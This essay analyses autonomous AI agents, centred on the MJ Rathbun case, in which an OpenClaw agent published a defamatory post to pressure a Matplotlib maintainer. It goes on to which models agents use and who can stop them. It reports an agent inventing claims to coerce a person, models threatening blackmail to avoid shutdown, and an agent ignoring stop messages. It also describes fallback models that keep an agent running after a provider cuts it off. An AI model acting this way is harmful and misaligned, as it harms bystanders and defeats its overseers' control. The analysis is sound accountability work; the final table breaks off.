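Whatever the request was, the user knew what had happened once the message arrived and could have told the gym. The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a rule for similar situations called ratification. Someone who knowingly keeps the benefit of another person's unauthorised act can become answerable for it as though they had authorised it. A program is not an agent in this legal sense, so the rule doesn't apply directly, but its reasoning still seems fair and is useful in the Rathbun case, where the operator also found out afterwards.

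### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Because coding agents had been flooding projects like his with poor contributions, Matplotlib required every submission to involve a human who understood the code.

In February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The change addressed an entry labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy jobs set aside for newcomers. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to write the code. He did this to give a beginner something to learn from, and an agent would not come back as a more experienced contributor. He closed the proposal.

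The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from a person either.

### The attack and the apology

The account replied on GitHub with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February.

The post ran to about 1,100 words and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. It claimed he had rejected the code because an AI that could do his work made him feel insecure. It used his own record of performance improvements to accuse him of hypocrisy, included personal information from elsewhere on the web, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute. One was that research into a contributor's history "is weaponizable", and another was to "fight back".

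Shambaugh describes this as the agent's attempt to bully its way into widely used software by damaging his reputation. He links it to Anthropic's tests from the previous year, in which models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. The comparison is loose, since a blackmailer offers silence in return for something, but this agent published first. Still, the post was clearly meant to make him reverse his decision, and a similar attack could work on a maintainer with less experience of AI or more to hide.

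The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in another blog post. The attack stayed online afterwards, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog without reading the GitHub discussion. This is only his impression of his own critics, but it fits how the post was written, since a reader would have needed an hour to check claims that a model produced in seconds.

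The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasted this with the Rathbun case, in which nobody could name the agent's owner and the agent had no reputation that it would suffer from losing. Readers of Ars Technica knew whom to blame, and the publication had a reputation to protect.

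### The operator's account

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent switched between models from several companies and ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data.

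The operator had told the agent to set its own reminders for almost everything: checking for mentions on GitHub, finding projects, proposing changes and answering comments. They had also told it to build a website and blog often about its work, so they could read that instead of receiving messages.

After that, according to the operator, they sent the agent only replies of five to ten words. Typical ones were "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment on one of its proposals, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to its attack, they wrote "you should act more professional".

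They said that they had not ordered the attack and had not read the post before it went up. (One clause of the statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, says that they *did* tell the agent how to respond. The sentences on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".)

If this account is true, the operator created most of the conditions for the attack without choosing the attack itself. They gave the agent a public blog, told it to write about its dealings on GitHub, and left it to handle replies on its own. The message "you respond, dont ask me" implies that the agent had been consulting them. ChaosGPT's owner switched off the approval step with a setting, and Rathbun's operator did much the same by telling the agent to stop asking.

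The operator never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

### A fairly tame SOUL.md

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, whose first lines included "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The file instructed the agent to have strong opinions, swear when appropriate, support free speech and not "stand down" if it was right. Under "The Only Real Rule", it told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private material, then added, "Everything else is fair game."

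Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone, and none of the elaborate tricks, such as nested role-play or strings of odd symbols, that people often use to get around a model's training and make it misbehave.

Much of it was not original. Several rules match, almost word for word, a prompt that OpenClaw offers to users whose agents seem bland. The user pastes the prompt into a chat, and the agent rewrites its SOUL.md to be blunter and funnier. The shared material includes the ban on opening with "Great question", the rule that brevity is mandatory, the phrase "Charm over cruelty" and the examples of when to swear. The prompt does not include the lines about being a god, free speech and not standing down.

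The prompt also includes an instruction to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. The default file had a warning about external actions, but the published file does not. The agent may have deleted it as instructed, since a rule about taking care before acting in public sounds like it belongs in such a handbook. That is a guess, because an operator or an earlier edit could also have removed it.

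A Chinese-language post on Indie Hackers, *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (2026), reproduces the prompt and credits it to OpenClaw's author. The post is dated 14 February, three days after the attack and a few days before the operator published SOUL.md. The prompt may well have circulated earlier. If it did not, the published file is at least partly newer than the attack and cannot fully explain it. A version history, which Shambaugh had asked for, would show when the prompt was added.

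SOUL.md is also only part of what the model reads. OpenClaw advises users to keep operating rules in a separate file, so a mild character description in SOUL.md doesn't rule out harsher instructions elsewhere.

### Three hypotheses

Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave his odds for each.

| Hypothesis | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | 59 hours of continuous activity; long posts in quick succession; an apology and no further attacks; the operator's statement |
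| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator with an unverifiable story; no full logs; the ability to message the agent at any time; six days of silence |
| A person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand, and there was no agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; the many people posing as agents on Moltbook |

The 59-hour figure comes from GitHub's public records. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract them, according to Shambaugh's third post, which is also in the AI Incident Database. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours into this period.

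This is good evidence that a program was running, and so that Shambaugh is right to put the chance of a person working by hand at only 5%. The length and speed of the posts also support this, as does the punctuation. The agent's posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used the curly ones that word processors insert and had spelling mistakes that the agent's posts did not.

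None of this is strong evidence about whether the operator gave the order. An operator could have sent a one-line instruction in the eighth hour, and the agent would still have done the research, written the post at machine speed and continued for another 51 hours. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but also that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

The evidence on whether the agent acted alone or followed orders is weaker. The operator had little reason to expect the post to be noticed, and a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise. The attack also stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was paying close attention. However, somebody created a RATHBUN crypto token an hour or two after the story spread on the forum Hacker News, which could have given the operator a financial motive. Shambaugh thinks opportunists more likely created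 the token, which is plausible given that a stranger launched another token, GOAT, within about an hour of a tweet.

The other main evidence that the agent acted alone is the operator's statement, the SOUL.md file and the agent's comments that its operator had corrected it only afterwards. All of it comes from the operator or from a machine the operator controlled. Odds of nearly four to one are reasonable as a judgement about what such agents tend to do, but the case provides little independent evidence for them.

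There was probably better evidence than the character file the operator published. OpenClaw's documentation mentions session transcripts that a user can keep for later checking, and such a transcript would have shown every message before the attack. The operator did not publish the transcripts. There might have been an innocent reason for this, since transcripts can contain personal details and the operator might have wanted to stay anonymous. But when an operator says the agent was responsible, usually only the operator can prove it.

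Shambaugh's first hypothesis has two versions: either the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md, or the agent made it combative through repeated edits. He cites the misspelt lines as signs of a human writer and the smoother ones as signs of a model. The operator said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, and mentioned the agent's early time on Moltbook. OpenClaw's stock prompt suggests a simpler combination of the two, in which the operator pasted in the prompt, the agent rewrote the file on request, and the operator added a few lines. In that case a model wrote the smooth sentences, but they are not a sign of drift because the operator asked for them.

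### Negligence and intent

Shambaugh thinks the precise explanation for the attack matters less than people assume, because whichever one is correct, harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right from the victim's point of view. A reader of his blog objected that uncertainty about who acted helps people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent error. The reader has a point about responsibility, because law and ordinary morality both treat a person who ordered an attack differently from one who carelessly let it happen.

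An operator who ordered the attack would be responsible for it, just as someone who hires a ghostwriter is responsible for what the ghostwriter writes. But Shambaugh estimates that it is three times as likely that nobody ordered the attack as that someone did. In that case, the question is whether the operator was negligent, meaning that they failed to take the care a reasonable person would take to prevent foreseeable harm.

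The operator's best defence is that the harm was hard to foresee. Shambaugh himself calls the case the first of its kind, and the file he published contains no malice. The case against the operator is that they only needed to foresee some kind of public quarrel, which was likely once they had given a program a public platform, told it never to back down when it was right, and told it to deal with critics without asking. Anyone who runs the same set-up now has the Rathbun case as a warning, so they cannot use the same defence.

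In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to show at least negligence about whether a statement was false. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. Negligence might be enough here, although a maintainer of widely used software might count as a public figure in a dispute about that software. A court would also have to decide whether someone who tells a program to run a site is the publisher of a post there that they have never read, and which sentences in the post state facts. Calling someone insecure is probably an opinion, while an invented detail about the maintainer's record may not be. Nobody has said publicly which country the operator lives in.

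Criminal law usually requires more. Another reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that blackmail requires intent, so someone who merely sent an agent to contribute code would probably not be guilty if it blackmailed a maintainer. This was a blog comment, not a legal opinion, but the difficulty is real. The threat of prison deters most people from blackmail, but it doesn't deter an agent, and the agent's operator may not have the intent that the crime requires.

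The operator's conduct after the attack is easier to judge. By their own account, they knew about the attack because the agent told them about the reaction to it. They sent one mild sentence and let the agent carry on. Even if the post came as a complete surprise, the operator left it online for six days, either by choice or by avoiding the decision.

### Blaming the software

A comment from the agent's account disputed that the operator was responsible, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its prompt. Shambaugh found the comment confused, partly because it also claimed that the agent had deployed itself. The argument fails regardless, because the operator had more complete control over the agent than an employer has over staff, and could have restored the approval step, removed the agent's access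 to the blog or switched off the machine.

In a comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a security expert's blog post about the case, Daniel Feenberg compared an AI to a typewriter, which cannot take responsibility for anything. His conclusion is sound, but a typewriter produces only what its user types. A dog is a closer comparison because the owner doesn't choose whom it bites, yet the law in many places can hold the owner liable, especially if the dog has bitten someone before.

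The AI Incident Database's record of the case lists both an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself as the agent's deployers. Listing the agent may just reflect how the editors fill in the form. It would be a poor principle for assigning responsibility, since a victim can't recover damages from an AI agent.

OpenClaw's developers carry some responsibility for their defaults, though less than the operator. They could not inspect every agent, any more than the makers of ElizaOS could. But they chose to let agents edit their own character, and published a prompt instructing agents to make themselves blunter and delete every rule that sounds corporate. On the help page with that prompt, they also warn users that personality is no excuse for sloppiness and that a public agent's tone has to suit its surroundings. Such a warning protects people less than a setting that requires approval before an agent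 publishes anything about a named person.

The companies behind the models may share the blame. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their ordinary websites. This is hard to assess, because a user could get the same text without asking for a "hit piece", perhaps by requesting a heartfelt response to discrimination. The operator's statement doesn't identify the model that wrote the post, so no company could check what its own safeguards had missed.

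### Finding the operator

Anyone Truth Terminal defamed could have sued Ayrey, but Shambaugh didn't know whom to sue. GitHub and the model companies may hold sign-up or payment records that a court could order them to hand over, and Shambaugh himself found clues to the operator's location. He therefore overstated the difficulty when he wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is impossible in practice. But a lawsuit against an unknown person is slow and expensive, and a careful operator could leave little to find, so most victims of a nasty blog post would give up.

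Professional bodies can enforce their rules more easily than open-source projects can, because they know their members and can expel them. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents began to complete actuaries' professional exams, the agents' creators would soon be identified and disciplined. Open-source projects accept work from anyone with a free account, which is a large part of why they succeed.

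Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable and let others trace an agent to its owner, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. GitHub could, for example, require every automated account to register a person responsible for it, without publishing the name. A malicious operator could get around this by registering a false name or passing the agent off as a human. The rule would work better on careless operators, who don't expect to do any harm and so have no plan to hide. If Shambaugh's estimate is right, Rathbun's operator was probably careless, and might have read the post by the end of 11 February if they had been required to register their name.

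No such rule applied, and Shambaugh chose not to pursue the operator. He kept the clues to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

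## Dependence: which models the agents ran on, and why

MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Few other operators seem to have taken this precaution. Most cases with a reported model involved a closed one, and the agent could take its next step only if the company running that model responded.

| Case | Model | Weights | Who ran the model | Source |
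|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | GPT-3.5, possibly with GPT-4 | Closed | OpenAI | The Decoder |
| Truth Terminal | Llama 70B with Ayrey's fine-tuning | Open | Not known | Agnew |
| ElizaOS agents | Each developer's choice | Either | Varies | Yu and colleagues |
| Project Vend | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4 and 4.5 | Closed | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic |
| AI Village, first four agents | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | Presumably OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Digest |
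| The Automaton | GPT-4o and others | Closed | OpenAI and Anthropic, through Conway's server | OKX, Cryptoast |
| OpenClaw agents | Each user's choice | Either | Varies | OpenClaw |
| Gym waiting list | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Not known | Willison |
| MJ Rathbun | Several, not named | Not known | Several companies, not named | AI Incident Database |

Six of these rows describe a single agent or project whose model is known, and five of the six used closed models. The sample is small, and it is skewed because Anthropic was testing its own model and AI Village exists to show the public what leading models can do. The rows for ElizaOS and OpenClaw each cover thousands of agents and could easily outweigh all the others. Outsiders can't count the ElizaOS agents by model because their developers rarely publish their settings.

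Truth Terminal is the clear exception. Ayrey wanted to retrain a model on his own strange material, and with open weights he could do so without asking anyone's permission. It is less clear where he ran the model. Its 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, so he may well have rented a server.

### Why operators chose closed models

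Operators mostly wanted a model that could use tools and follow a plan without losing track of it. In their README from early 2026, OpenClaw's developers accepted any model but strongly recommended a Claude subscription with Opus 4.6, which they thought handled long texts and resisted prompt injection better. The sample settings also specified Opus 4.6.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, weaker models and models heavily compressed to fit on a small machine are easier to hijack through prompt injection. The choice of model is therefore partly a security decision for an unattended agent that reads strangers' messages and can also spend money or delete files.

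The fit between model and framework also favoured closed models. The OpenClaw user who spent over $400 in a week on Claude wrote on Hugging Face that everything worked dramatically better with it, and thought this was because the framework had been developed around Claude. When he tried OpenAI's Codex in the same framework, it kept asking for confirmation, even before downloading a model he had told it to run. This is one person's experience, and because both models he compared were closed, it is better evidence that fit matters than that closed models are superior.

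Defaults pushed people the same way. OpenClaw's built-in short names for models, such as "opus", "gpt" and "gemini", all refer to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Someone who wants an open-weight model has to type its full name or define a new short one. Three years earlier, Auto-GPT was written for two OpenAI models.

Hardware was a bigger obstacle. An operator using an API needs only a key and a way to pay, but the stronger open models are far too large to run on most home computers. Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, has 196 billion weights, which take up about 98 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. NVIDIA's guide to running OpenClaw locally recommends a model with 27 billion weights for graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and models with about 9 to 12 billion for cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes.

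An API also costs very little to start using, though the bill can grow quickly. Companies charge by the token, which in this context means a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes and has nothing to do with crypto. Suppose an agent wakes 48 times a day, reads 20,000 tokens each time and writes 500. At the prices in OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026), a list from May, it would cost this much to run for 30 days:

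| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $97 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $1.20 | $4.00 | $37 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $9.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.25 | $0.38 | $7.50 |

These sums leave out discounts for text the model has read before, and a busy agent would use far more tokens. But they show that price was never a reason to choose Claude over its cheaper rivals. People rented a model instead of running one at home because renting cost little to start and needed no hardware of their own. An open-weight model on somebody else's server has the same advantages, so only quality and fit favoured the closed models specifically.

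Most operators also had no wish to hide. ChaosGPT's owner filmed the run, Sage and Andon Labs put their names to their agents, and the crypto projects wanted as much attention as possible. Operators who don't expect a provider to object have little reason to use a worse model just in case it does. This pattern may partly reflect which cases are known, since an operator who hid successfully would not be in the table. Even Rathbun's operator only prevented each company from seeing all of the agent's activity, and every company could still see the requests it received and refuse them.

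### What a four-month gap means

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

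The gap between open and closed models differs somewhat on other measures. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another composite index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An operator choosing a model that day would have cared more about the nine-point gap than the 3.4-month lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of interpreting photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

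All these figures are for the best open models, which most people can't run at home. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is more realistic for a home computer, and its hosted version scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 and came out in April 2025, ten months before the Qwen model. The margins of error overlap, so the exact lag is uncertain, but it is probably well over four months. Compressing the model to fit on a home computer would, if anything, make it perform worse.

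A small difference in quality can matter a great deal to an agent, because its errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the job, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For illustration:

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |

The two models would seem almost the same in a short conversation, but over 200 steps one would succeed nearly three times as often as the other. Nobody can convert 8 index points into a success rate per step, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. The formula also underestimates success, since an agent can notice a mistake and go back. But noticing mistakes takes skill too, and the AI Village agents went weeks without noticing that they had the previous year's fundraising total wrong.

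How much a four-month lag matters depends on the job. Truth Terminal's posts did not build on one another as the steps in a software project do, and a bad one could simply be funny. An agent that manages a shop or a wallet has much less room for error. For many jobs, though, the model only has to be good enough, and the lag may make no difference. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 149.9 of Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's newest model when Steinberger began OpenClaw in November 2025.

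### The shift during 2026

The best public evidence on which models OpenClaw agents use comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hundreds of models. It publishes the number of tokens each model processed for OpenClaw over the previous 30 days.

Open models were already popular across OpenRouter when OpenClaw took off. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* reports that MiniMax M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were the two most used models there in February 2026, after a year in which American models dominated. In OpenRouter's overall ranking from that month, OpenClaw was the largest app, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 both ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the model OpenClaw's developers were recommending.

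By May, OpenClaw's traffic was spread over many models. GLM 5 Turbo led with 885 billion tokens, followed by MiniMax M2.7 with 859 billion and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 827 billion. Anthropic was still the largest supplier. Its four models in the top twenty accounted for 1.8 trillion tokens, or 23% of the top-twenty total.

Not all the Chinese models on that list were open. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, was available only through an API, according to Epoch AI. Closed models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba processed about 40% of the tokens in the top twenty, and models that OpenRouter or Epoch AI describes as open processed about 27%. The remaining third went to models such as GLM 5 Turbo and the two from MiniMax, whose entries on the list don't show whether the weights are open.

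By autumn 2026 the American closed models had dropped out of the ten most used with OpenClaw, according to OpenRouter's figures. StepFun's Step 5 Preview had 6.72 trillion tokens, more than half of the top-ten total. The others were versions of MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM, plus one model from NVIDIA. The tenth model had 165 billion tokens, so no Claude model had more than that on OpenRouter, whereas Sonnet 4.6 had five times as many in May.

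This shows a move away from Anthropic and Google, but not necessarily to open-weight models. StepFun had described its earlier Step 3.5 Flash as open source, but OpenRouter's figures don't show whether Step 5 Preview is open too. If it is closed, most of the tokens in the top ten still went through a closed model.

The rankings also omit anyone who pays Anthropic or OpenAI directly, and those are the people most likely to use Claude or GPT. OpenRouter cautions that token totals do not measure users, requests or money spent, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same text. A few operators with very busy agents could move a model several places in the rankings. The investor Tunguz calculates that open-weight models processed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify, but adds that they account for only a fraction of all model use.

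The most likely reasons for the shift are lower prices and better models. Z.ai's GLM rose from 146.6 on Epoch AI's index in February to 149.9 in April, and it cost much less than Claude. The best closed models also improved, so GLM did not catch up with them, but it could do more jobs than before. Anthropic also gave some users a reason to switch in March, when it limited the use of its subscriptions with agents like OpenClaw.

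Early in the year OpenClaw suited one company's models, but that advantage was shrinking too. Within months, other companies were building models for the framework. OpenRouter's entry for GLM 5 Turbo describes a model that Z.ai had optimised for "agent-driven environments such as OpenClaw", and the one for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro also mentions OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers stopped recommending Claude as well, and in a later version of the README they recommend only the strongest recent model available to the user.

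### Renting an open-weight model

An operator who switches from Claude to GLM may still depend on a provider. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide for users affected by Anthropic's new limits, describes two quite different ways to switch.

In the first option, the user creates an access key at Hugging Face, pastes it into OpenClaw and picks a model such as GLM-5. Hugging Face then forwards each request to a company that runs the model. The guide calls this the fastest way back to a capable agent. The agent still depends on outside companies, as it did before, because Hugging Face can revoke the key and the company running the model can refuse the requests.

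In the second, the user downloads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and runs it on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. OpenClaw sends its requests to an address on that computer. The settings still have a field for an API key, and the guide fills it with the name of the program that runs the model, since no company issues one.

An operator who rents open weights can still choose between hosts for the same model. Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 in both a version labelled as coming from the hosting company Fireworks and one without that label, and it tested GLM-4.7 through another host, Together. If one host drops a customer, another can supply the same weights, although it may compress them more or run them less well. An operator using a closed model can move only to another host that the developer has approved, and has to switch models if the developer wants the operator cut off from every host.

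| Arrangement | Who can cut off the model | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer or its chosen host | Switch to a different model, or perhaps another approved host |
| Open weights on a rented service | The host or the router | Move the same model to another host |
| Open weights on the operator's own machine | Nobody outside, as far as the model is concerned | – |

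The switch can be automatic. OpenClaw supports many providers, including several that host open models, and lets users name fallback models in advance. If a request fails, the program tries any other keys the user has for the same provider, then the fallback models in order. A revoked key would probably trigger this process, because failed log-ins are among the errors that make the program skip a key. The fallback model gets the same notes and character file.

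A fallback model may be easier to trick than the one it replaces. OpenClaw's developers seem to have considered this, because if the user has picked a model for a conversation and it is unavailable, the program shows an error instead of using a fallback. Scheduled jobs do use fallbacks by default, so an agent that works mainly on a timer could lose its provider overnight and switch to another before its operator wakes up.

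## Revocability: who could stop the agents, and who did

A model company can't easily stop an agent that can quickly switch to another company's model. But the agent also needs a machine to run on, accounts to act through and usually a way to pay, and someone can normally withdraw each of these. Between 2023 and 2026, operators, platforms and, for cost reasons, one model company all limited unleashed agents.

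### Five parties and what each can see

| Party | What it can see | What it can withdraw | How soon the agent can find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything, if the operator reads the logs | The program, its files and its keys | Never, unless a copy runs elsewhere |
| Model provider | The text of each request to its own models | The API key, or the model itself | Seconds with a fallback model, otherwise when the operator enters a new key |
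| Server host | Who rents the machine, how long it runs and which sites it contacts | The machine | Minutes or hours, if the operator has a backup |
| Platform | Posts, messages and log-ins | The account | Minutes for a new account, perhaps years for the same following |
| Payment service | Amounts, dates and recipients | The card or account | As long as it takes to set up another one |

The operator has the most complete power to stop an agent, but only if they use the right controls. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email while she sent it messages telling it to stop, because a message is just more text input to the model. Ending the program stops the agent regardless of how the model responds to messages.

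The model provider can see the agent's goal, character file and recent notes, because every request includes them. A request that produces a threatening email will therefore often contain the reason for the threat. But the provider receives a huge number of requests, and nobody at the company will read this one unless software flags it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for the use of their models and reserve the right to suspend customers who break them, but they have to notice a violation before they can act on it.

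A server host normally knows much less, because the traffic between an agent and a model company is encrypted. The host can see that a machine contacts Anthropic every half hour, but it can't read the messages. A platform sees what the agent did to other people but not why, and it is the party a victim can most easily reach. The threat of suspension matters more to some agents than to others. A coding agent would lose little if it had to start again with a new account, while Truth Terminal would lose an audience of a quarter of a million people.

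Payment services can stop an operator's card, but an ordinary crypto wallet can't be stopped in the same way. Allen and colleagues explain that blockchains are designed to resist censorship, so they should stay available to a user even if hostile parties control some of the computers that run them. US rules leave a similar gap, because in 2013 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, classified companies that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An authority that wants to cut off an agent's money would probably have to go through an exchange, but an agent that pays for its server and model in crypto may never need one.

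The table omits developers of agent frameworks because people run the software on their own machines. OpenClaw's developers can change the defaults in the next version, but they cannot remotely shut down copies already running.

### X and the ElizaOS accounts

Platforms have used their power to suspend accounts, though their reasons are often unclear. In 2023 a forum user said that Twitter had banned ChaosGPT, but that claim alone doesn't establish that the ban happened. The clearest case came around June 2025, when X suspended the accounts of ElizaOS and its founder, Shaw Walters.

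The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* describes a wider sweep that also hit the accounts of the trading tools GMGN, Bloom Trading and BullX. X gave no explanation and did not reply to the site's questions. People in the industry guessed that the accounts had misused livestreams or broken the rules of X's API.

Walters's company, Eliza Labs, sued X in late August. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), the company claimed that X had obtained technical information from it, launched copycat products and suspended the accounts without warning. Eliza Labs also said that X had pressed it to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month in the weeks before the suspension, and that it had declined.

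The order of events matters to this claim, and both reported versions of it come from Eliza Labs, the company suing X. OECD's *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp for Alleged AI IP Theft* (2025) describes X extracting the technology first and then suspending the accounts. But Squiffs, in *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X*, reports that X allegedly kept asking for information through June, July and August. If so, much of the exchange took place while the accounts were suspended, and Eliza Labs may have answered questions in the hope of getting them back.

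No court ruled on the dispute. A Texas court dismissed Eliza Labs' antitrust claims at the company's own request, so the headline of MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) does not mean that X won. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so Eliza Labs cannot bring the claims again. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* confirms that both sides had agreed to it. Within days, apparently as part of a settlement, X restored the two accounts, which had been suspended for about six months.

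MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025) reports that the token rose by more than 150% in 24 hours. Holders evidently thought the project depended heavily on X, even though it was built on decentralisation.

The suspension probably affected the agents much less. ElizaOS is free software, so agents that other people ran with it would have kept running. Some agents may have lost their own accounts too, because MLex describes the suit as being about the removal of AI agents from X. The Block, however, mentions only the accounts of the company and its founder. An agent that lost its account could still have traded or posted elsewhere.

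### Anthropic and the OpenClaw subscriptions

Anthropic's restrictions on OpenClaw affected far more agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, though not all used Claude.

Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, $200 for one of the larger plans, for a usage allowance meant for a person typing. Many OpenClaw users had connected their agents to this allowance. Anthropic ended this in stages. In February 2026 a user warned on Hugging Face that the company would ban anyone who tried it. Anthropic added further limits in March, and on 4 April it stopped OpenClaw agents from using the allowance at all. It planned to apply the same rule to every other outside framework in the following weeks.

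Anthropic made Claude subscribers pay separately for OpenClaw usage, which headlines overstated as cutting OpenClaw off. It told subscribers by email that such tools "will draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription", as quoted in InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026). Subscribers could keep the agent connected and pay for what it used, or get an API key and pay the normal API price. Anthropic also offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and up to 30% off prepaid usage. The change did not affect anyone already paying through the API.

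Anthropic's stated reason was capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web adds that an agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices. That seems high for a typical user, since the one on Hugging Face was shocked to have spent just over $400 in a week. But even $400 a week comes to about $1,700 a month, more than eight times the price of the $200 plan, so the explanation doesn't need the extreme figure. (API prices include a margin, so Anthropic's own loss on such a user would have been smaller.)

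Steinberger suspected another motive and accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then shutting out open source. He had announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, which promised to support the foundation taking over OpenClaw. Anthropic's competing product, Claude Code, stayed in the subscription. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate and, by their account, won a one-week delay.

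The two explanations are compatible. A company short of computing power has good reason to start with the customers who use the most, and little reason to spare those using a product linked to a rival. The warning on Hugging Face appeared five days after Steinberger's announcement and refers to the ban as already known, which slightly weakens the theory that Anthropic acted because he had joined a rival.

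For most agents, the result was a higher bill or a different model. The Next Web reports that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much. The user on Hugging Face had already found that a $10-a-month MiniMax subscription could take an agent "very far". An agent that switched to MiniMax kept its notes, character and accounts.

### When a company retires a model

A closed model can also disappear because its developer retires it. The model then stops answering everybody, however well or badly their agents behave.

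Switching to a newer model takes an attentive operator little work, because the notes and the character file still work with it. The replacement may behave differently, so it is worth checking on for a while. An operator who fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's service has more to lose, because the persona is in weights that the developer holds. Truth Terminal does not face this risk, because Ayrey fine-tuned an open-weight model.

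Retiring a closed model matters most for agents whose operators have forgotten them. If an agent is set to use only that model, with no fallback, it stops working the day the model is retired. Closed models therefore give abandoned agents a rough expiry date, as an expiring payment card would. Nobody designed this as a safety measure, and an agent with a list of fallback models can keep running.

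### Who intervened in each case

| Case | Who intervened | What they did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Possibly Twitter | Banned the account, according to one forum user | Unclear |
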